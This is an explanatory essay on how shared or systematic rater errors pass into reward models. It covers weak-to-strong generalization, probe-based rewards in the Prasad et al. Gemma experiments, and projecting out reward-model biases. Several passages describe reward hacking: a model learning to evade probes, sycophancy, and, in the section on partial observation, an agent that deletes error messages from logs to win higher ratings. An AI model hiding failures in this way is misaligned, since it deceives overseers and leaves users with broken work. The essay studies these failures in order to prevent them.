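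*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) identifies conditions under which the student's error shrinks as the square of the supervisor's. Cutting the supervisor's error to a tenth would then cut the student's to about a hundredth. Under other conditions, the student improves less or not at all. The paper's supervisor is weak because its network is narrow, so the result does not cover a supervisor that holds a false belief.

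Most explanations assume the student has some advantage over its supervisor, such as greater capacity, stronger limits on how closely it can fit the labels, or training that is stopped early. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) examines whether a student with none of these advantages could still outperform its supervisor.

### A small set of carefully checked labels

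Developers could also try to remove the errors before training. A developer might choose 10,000 answers and have many people check each one without a time limit, until they are nearly certain of every label, instead of collecting ten million hurried ratings. A reward model trained on this set would score all other answers.

Careful checking removes individual slips and many of the errors that paid raters share because they are rushed or lack expertise. It does not remove errors that also appear in the checkers' reference works, such as the old count of 48 human chromosomes.

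Even a few shared errors could matter. If ten of the 10,000 labels are wrong in a way the checkers' shared beliefs would predict, the formula above gives the truth a total penalty of 10,000 × h(0.001), or about 114 bits, and gives the rule that describes the checkers' beliefs no penalty. This difference would outweigh an initial advantage of 4 bits for the truth, but not one of 1,000 bits. Ten random errors would add the same penalty to both rules.

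In the dialogue, Tyre asked whether the problem would disappear if the raters knew everything. Wentworth replied that ratings and reality would then agree throughout training, so the ratings could not determine which one the model learned to pursue. That would depend on other influences, such as which concept is simpler, and the model might still treat the two differently in new situations.

For this reason, defenders of the proposal say that most of the difficulty lies in generalization. They separate two problems: generalizing from correct labels on easy questions to harder questions, and generalizing from labels that are sometimes wrong, mostly on hard questions. Careful checking solves the second. But people can be nearly certain only about questions they can answer, and developers most need a reward model for questions people can't answer. Researchers would still have to work out which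 rules a model naturally extends from easy questions to hard ones.

Burns and colleagues found that this can fail even with correct labels. They trained models on easy chess puzzles, setting the maximum difficulty rating between 800 and 1300. The models often improved on puzzles rated up to 1500 or higher, but on puzzles rated 2000 or above they did no better than without the training, and sometimes slightly worse. Training sets that included harder examples generally led to higher accuracy on language questions, although large models often did well after training on easy ones.

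As an easier substitute for careful checking, they also tried keeping only the 5–20% of labels in which the weak supervisor was most confident. This helped when about 60% of the labels were correct, but no longer helped when about 70–80% were. A supervisor's confidence would be even less useful for detecting shared errors if people feel as sure of a popular myth as of a fact.

Jan Leike, who worked on the study, acknowledges in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* that using the method where nobody can check the answers involves a "leap of faith on generalization". He suggests, among other options, using such a reward model only to evaluate a system trained another way. He says his team had not yet studied how well the reward model would hold up if another model were trained to maximise its scores.

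### False beliefs and mistaken values

Yudkowsky argues that training corrects false beliefs more readily than mistaken values. In point 21 of his list for MIRI, he writes that when a system has a wrong belief, "reality hits back" at its wrong predictions. For example, a model that overestimated the safe dose of a medicine tenfold would assign a low probability to hospital reports of overdoses at that dose. Each report in the training text would add to the model's training penalty, and the adjustments that reduce this penalty would tend to correct the belief.

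A mistaken value need not lead to any wrong prediction. A model that raters have taught to prefer comforting answers to accurate ones could still predict every event correctly. As long as comforting answers earn high ratings, training will not correct this preference. Yudkowsky adds that questions about the world have essentially one set of right answers, while many different sets of values are internally consistent. He concludes that as AI systems become more powerful, their abilities will extend to new situations more reliably than their good behaviour.

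The contrast is less sharp in practice, because training works against a false belief only if the corpus contains evidence against it and the model connects that evidence to the belief. Krestnikov's small models failed to make this connection. Beliefs with few observable consequences, such as a wrong date for a minor battle, could persist however long the model trains if most sources repeat them.

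What people value is also partly a factual question. Diaries, complaints and novels contain a great deal of evidence that people resent being deceived, even by someone who wants to comfort them. A model that didn't represent this would predict such text badly, so training should make its concept of what people value more accurate. This would not change what the model itself pursues. Wentworth made the same distinction between having a concept of happiness and aiming at it. Training on this text also wouldn't correct a moral view that nearly all the writers shared, because attributing that view to them would make the model's predictions correct.

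Even if reality does not correct a model's values, the model need not come to value high ratings. In the dialogue, Wentworth attributes a more hopeful view to another researcher, Alex Turner, who thinks a model trained on examples of happy and unhappy people might come to pursue happiness itself, even though pursuing the labels would have earned slightly more reward. Wentworth notes that point 20 does not rule this out, because it concerns only what happens if a system maximises its ratings.

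## Rewards read from a model's internal representations

Training a model on ratings does not determine which of its concepts it will pursue. With a reward read from the model's internal representations, the developer chooses the concept by deciding what the probe should read.

### Training a model to correct its own claims

Prasad and colleagues used this approach on Gemma 3, a Google model with 12 billion parameters. They asked it roughly 21,000 questions on subjects such as medicine, law and history, four times each. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out nearly five million verifiable claims in the answers and checked them using web searches. It marked 65% as supported and 23% as unsupported. The researchers treat unsupported claims as false. Gemini checked each claim twice, and the researchers kept a verdict only when both checks agreed.

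They then showed Gemma each false claim, told it that a grader had flagged the claim, and had it keep, retract or correct the claim. Gemini graded the results. Only 15% of the corrections fixed the error, while 69% of the retractions withdrew the right thing. The researchers used all these labels to train four probes, which estimate:

- where each claim begins and ends
- whether the claim is false
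- whether a correction fixed the error
- whether a retraction withdrew the right thing

During reinforcement learning, the probes for locating and judging claims find passages for Gemma to reconsider, and the probes for corrections and retractions score its response. The reward for a specific correction is the probe's estimate of the probability that it fixed the error, limited to between 0.1 and 0.95. Retractions are easier, so the researchers multiply retraction scores by 0.65. If the probes give a correction and a retraction each an 80% chance of success, the correction receives 0.8 and the retraction 0.52. A further adjustment keeps corrections at about 60% of responses.

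The probes do not measure writing quality, so the original Gemma model also checks each response. Unreadable text gets a reward of −0.2, and a response that is too vague or mentions the grading gets a reward of zero.

### The effect on false claims

Prasad and colleagues report that the full system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model, and they break down where the reduction came from.

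| Stage | False claims per answer |
|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 |
| After training, with no interruptions | 15.8 |
| With the model's corrections inserted as it writes | 9.6 |
| After counting errors the corrections fixed or introduced | 7.4 |

Training alone removed only about 10% of the false claims. The largest gain came from interrupting the model and inserting its corrections into the answer, which made the model more careful in the text that followed. The first row of the next table shows that this partly worked without reinforcement learning. All three models in the table used the probes and inserted corrections, with one attempt at each correction.

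| Model | Reduction in false claims |
|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 31% |
| Gemma trained to imitate the probes' training examples (one run) | 39% |
| Gemma trained with the probe reward | 57% |

The researchers also compared the probes with Gemma's own ratings of its corrections. The untrained model wrote 256 responses to each flagged claim, and the researchers selected one using either the probes or Gemma's written scores from 1 to 10. A single response without selection resolved 17% of the false claims that the probes had caught, compared with 22% when selecting by Gemma's scores and 34% when selecting by the probes. Gemma's activations therefore contained information about the quality of its corrections that its written scores did not. In an earlier version of the project, training on the written scores made the model produce more false claims, but the researchers lacked the resources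 to repeat that test with the final method.

None of these comparisons involved human ratings, so they do not show whether the probes would beat ordinary RLHF. Gemini also supplied both the training labels and the final grades. If it consistently mistook a false claim for a true one, the probes could learn the mistake and Gemini would grade it as correct. The researchers checked more than 500 examples by hand to reduce this risk.

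### Cost and accuracy during training

Computing the probe rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800. Prasad and colleagues estimate that Gemini with web search would have cost at least $344,000 for the same number of judgements, about 90 times as much. The comparison leaves out the labels needed to train the probes. At the same price of 3.5 cents per search request, the labels would have cost roughly $60,000. However, a developer could reuse the probes in later training runs.

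Training against a probe can make it less reliable, because the model may learn to write text that scores well without doing what the developer wanted. To limit this, the researchers ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it read the new model's text. The reward still produced real improvements as measured by Gemini, with the share of caught false claims that a single response resolved rising from 17% to 52% during training.

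After training, the researchers ran the reward probes on the new model's own activations and used them to choose among 32 responses. The chosen responses resolved about 55% of the caught false claims, the same share as when the probes ran on the frozen copy. The model also made as many claims per answer as before, so it had not simply become more evasive. Prasad and colleagues caution that longer training might still lead a model to evade the probes.

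### Three places where errors enter

Errors in the training text can carry over into the reward, because a probe can only detect what the model has learned. If nearly every source repeats a wrong date, Gemma's activations will probably represent it as a fact. Gemini's web search would find many of the same sources, so the labels would be wrong too. Where the web contains both a myth and its correction, the result depends on which one the probe tracks.

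The labels can also be wrong. Suppose Gemini makes random errors on 10% of its checks. Two checks of the same claim would then both be wrong 1% of the time and both be right 81% of the time. The researchers kept only verdicts on which both checks agreed, so about 1.2% of those would be wrong. But if a misleading web page causes the error, both checks will probably find the page and agree on the wrong answer.

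The developer can also choose the wrong concept for a probe to measure. Prasad and colleagues trained the correction and retraction probes only on claims that Gemini had marked as false, so the probes estimate how a response dealt with a claim on the assumption that the claim was false. In use, about 15% of the claims the system flagged were true. The published reward rules give Gemma points for correcting or retracting a claim, but none for defending it. Before training, Gemma kept 29% to 44% of the true claims that the probes had flagged by mistake, and after training it kept almost none. More accurate labels would not have prevented this, because the training examples for these probes included no true claims.

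Even a simple concept like "correct" may correspond to several signals. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, trained a probe to predict, before a model began to answer, whether it would solve a problem. They labelled the data by checking final answers, without using raters' opinions. Fewer than 1% of the numbers in a layer's activations were enough for the prediction. In one experiment, setting those numbers to zero cut a model's accuracy on a mathematics test from 75.2% to 37.0% but barely changed how well it recalled facts. Xu and colleagues call these experiments preliminary. If the result holds, a probe that predicts success in mathematics may be of little use for judging whether a factual claim is true.

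### Scattered and consistent errors in the labels

A small example shows how wrong labels affect a simple probe. A developer has 1,000 answers, half of them correct and half wrong, and half of each group sound confident. Let T be 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and let C be 1 for a confident answer and −1 for a cautious one. The probe reads only these two features from the activations and gives each answer the score

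aT + bC.

Each label y is 1 for "correct" or −1 for "wrong". Training chooses the weights a and b that minimise the average squared difference between the scores and the labels. Because T and C are unrelated in this set, training sets a to the average of yT and b to the average of yC. With perfect labels, a = 1 and b = 0.

Now suppose 300 of the labels are wrong. If the errors are scattered evenly, the labels match T on 700 answers and contradict it on 300, so

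a = (700 − 300)/1,000 = 0.4.

The errors favour confident and cautious answers equally, so b stays at 0.

Suppose instead that the raters are swayed by confidence. They accept 150 of the 250 answers that are confident but wrong, and reject 150 of the 250 that are cautious but correct. There are still 300 errors, so a is still 0.4. But the labels now match C on 800 answers and contradict it on 200, so

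b = (800 − 200)/1,000 = 0.6.

| Answer | Score with perfect labels | With scattered errors | With errors that follow confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and confident | 1 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Correct and cautious | 1 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Wrong and confident | −1 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| Wrong and cautious | −1 | −0.4 | −1.0 |

Scattered errors shrink the scores, but every correct answer still scores higher than every wrong one. When the errors depend on an answer's confidence, a confident wrong answer scores higher than a cautious correct one. More labels would not help, because they reduce only the chance variation in each weight, typically from about 0.03 with 1,000 labels to 0.01 with 10,000, while b stays near 0.6. *ABC-Align* (2026) simulates the same contrast with 20 features, where random noise affects individual comparisons but a biased teacher's weights differ from the true ones in a fixed direction.

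Scattered errors have little effect on the probe because its two weights cannot store 300 exceptions. A model large enough to memorise every label could reproduce both the scattered and the consistent errors. Consistent errors mislead the probe through a feature it can read. If this probe could not read C, it would learn a = 0.4 and rank the answers correctly, even with the biased labels.

Because the probe is simple, it will also mostly ignore correct labels that conflict with Gemma's representation, as when Gemma represents a popular myth as true and Gemini labels it false. A few correct labels therefore cannot repair an error in the representation itself.

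Real probes are more flexible than this one. Judging by its published design, Prasad and colleagues' correction probe has about eight million weights, and it was trained on about 490,000 labels. The probe is less than a thousandth of Gemma's size, but it has enough weights that it could memorise some wrong labels.

### Experiments with wrong labels

Several studies from 2026 trained complete reward models on deliberately corrupted labels. In one of them, *Beyond Binary Preferences*, a reward model's accuracy on a standard test fell only from 84.3% to 75.7% when half of its training labels were arbitrary. When all of the labels were arbitrary, its accuracy was 53.2%, little better than chance.

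Random errors can still bias a reward model. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes reward models trained on human preferences after the researchers randomly swapped the preferred and rejected answers in some pairs. With half of the pairs swapped, the labels contained no information about quality, yet the correlation between an answer's length and its score rose to 0.39, from 0.16 with the original labels. In the two-feature example, random errors leave b at zero, but a real reward model's scores can depend on a surface feature such as length when the labels are uninformative.

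*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) compared training on a probe's labels with training on the original human ones. With a training method called IPO, a model trained on the probe's labels won 76.2% of comparisons in a small human evaluation against one trained on 50,000 original labels. With another method, DPO, the model trained on the probe's labels did worse than the one trained on the originals.

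The IPO result could mean that the probe had filtered out some of the raters' individual errors, but the experiment did not identify which human labels were wrong. No published study seems to have added known shared errors to human labels and then compared an internal reward with a reward model trained on the same labels. Such a study could use the confidence example by swapping labels only where a wrong answer sounds more confident than the correct one.

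### A rater who sees only part of what happened

Raters can share an error simply because they all see the same incomplete record. Leon Lang and colleagues analysed this problem mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024). They assume that a rater sees an observation o and rates it by imagining what might have happened. The rating is then

Σ B(s | o) G(s),

where B(s | o) is the probability the rater gives to a full sequence of events s after seeing o, and G(s) is how good that sequence really is. With unlimited ratings, RLHF learns to reward what the rater believes happened.

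Suppose two AI agents install software and a rater sees only the final log. A successful installation is worth 1 and a failed one 0. The rater thinks that a log without error messages means a 90% chance of success, and that a log with errors means failure.

| Agent | Installations completed | Logs without errors | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves error messages visible | 70% | 70% | 0.63 |
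| Deletes error messages | 60% | 100% | 0.90 |

The agent that completes fewer installations gets the higher ratings. A thousand raters with the same log and the same beliefs would give the same result. Lang and colleagues prove that a system that maximises these ratings must make the rater overestimate its behaviour more, underestimate it less, or both, compared with a system that does what the rater really wants. The only exception is when the same behaviour is best by both standards.

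They also show that a developer who knows exactly what the rater sees and believes can sometimes work out the correct reward from the ratings. Usually, though, several different rewards would have produced the same ratings.

A probe might offer another solution. If the developer gives the model the full record but trains the probe on ratings based only on the log, the labels are wrong whenever the log hides a failure. These errors are consistent, so a probe that detects whether the log looks clean will fit the labels better than one that detects whether the installation worked. Lang has suggested showing the model only what the rater saw during the probe's training, so that the ratings are reasonable judgements of the evidence the model has. The developer later gives the model the full record and hopes that the probe still reads the same concept. Lang regards this as a case of weak-to-strong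 generalization.

The ratings alone cannot guarantee this. While the model sees only the log, "the installation worked" and "a rater would think it worked" can lead to the same estimate every time. The estimates differ only when the model sees the deleted messages, and by then the probe has already learned to read one or the other. The method also needs raters whose beliefs are roughly accurate. If raters assume that 90% of installations with clean logs succeed when only 60% do, their labels are too generous even for the evidence they saw.

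### Removing a known bias from a reward model

A developer who knows what bias the raters share may be able to remove it from inside the reward model. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tried this on five public reward models. Four were recent models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and the fifth was based on DeBERTa, an older language model.

The method starts with pairs of answers that differ in only one respect. For example, one gives the answer directly and the other adds "I'm not entirely sure". The researchers average the final-layer activations for each version and subtract one average from the other. Scaled to length 1, the difference is a direction p that represents hedging. For any new answer with activations h, the reward model then computes its score from

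h − (p · h)p

instead of from h. The number p · h measures how strongly the activations point in the hedging direction, so the subtraction removes that part and leaves the rest. In the two-feature example, this would delete C and leave a score of 0.4T, which ranks the answers correctly.

Fein and colleagues studied length using school mathematics problems, because they could lengthen a correct solution without making it wrong. The concise solutions averaged 171 words, the long ones 477 and the incorrect ones 184. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one, before and after the researchers removed the length direction.

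| Reward model | Concise correct solution, before and after | Long correct solution, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5%, 45.8% | 83.7%, 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen, 0.6 billion | 79.3%, 78.9% | 67.5%, 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen, 8 billion | 84.9%, 84.5% | 71.0%, 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama, 8 billion | 81.2%, 81.9% | 56.2%, 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama, 8 billion | 75.2%, 75.3% | 67.7%, 69.8% |

Unlike DeBERTa, the newer models penalised long solutions, apparently because their developers had overcorrected for the usual preference for length. Removing the direction mostly closed the gap, except in Skywork-Llama. DeBERTa had done well on long solutions only because its bias favoured them. It had never learned to judge them, so removing the direction reduced its accuracy to about the level of guessing.

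Adding an expression of uncertainty to the correct answer also lowered the accuracy of all five models, by an average of 22.6 percentage points. After the removal, this penalty was below two points for every model, and for two of them it became a small advantage. Position bias, a preference for answers in a certain place in a list, was harder to remove. On multiple-choice mathematics questions, the standard deviation of DeBERTa's accuracy across positions fell from 27.7 points to 4.3, but two of the other models hardly improved.

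Removing all three biases together only slightly reduced average accuracy on a broad test of reward models, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

### Biases that no single direction captured

The method failed for sycophancy, the tendency to favour answers that agree with the user. Fein and colleagues selected questions on which each reward model normally preferred the correct answer. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models preferred the suggestion 24% to 63% of the time.

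Removing an "agreement" direction often reduced useful agreement along with the harmful kind. On a mixed set of reasoning tasks, the larger Skywork-Qwen model's agreement with wrong suggestions fell from 36.5% to 16.0%, but its agreement with correct suggestions on questions it would otherwise have got wrong also fell, from 57.0% to 16.8%. For AllenAI-Llama on mathematics questions, the removal raised harmful agreement from 75.6% to 88.7%. Users are often right, so a direction that separates agreement from disagreement may also contain part of what separates right answers from wrong ones.

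Fein and colleagues also found that reward models give higher or lower scores to text that resembles the writing of particular language models. The correlations averaged about 0.1 but reached 0.37 for one combination. They argue that a single direction cannot remove this bias because style is hard to separate from content and the effect of style depends on the question.

To use the method, a developer must already suspect a particular bias and be able to write examples that differ only in the relevant feature. Testing for length bias required problems with checkable answers, so that length could change while correctness stayed the same. The developer also has to know how an unbiased reward model would rank the examples. For example, it should rank a direct correct answer at least as high as a hedged one, and both above a wrong answer.

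These requirements are hard to meet when the raters share a factual error. To build a direction for the belief in learning styles, the developer would have to know that the belief is false, and could then correct the labels instead. Building a general direction for "popular but false" would require many known misconceptions, and the direction might not extend to ones nobody has noticed.

Removing one bias can also strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026), a length penalty shortened a model's answers as intended but made the model overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions. Training had shifted towards other features that the reward model favoured. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a developer cannot always distinguish this outcome from a successful correction by scoring a fixed set of test answers, even if the developer knows the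 true value of every answer. The trained model writes answers unlike those in the test, so the developer has to check the new answers as well.
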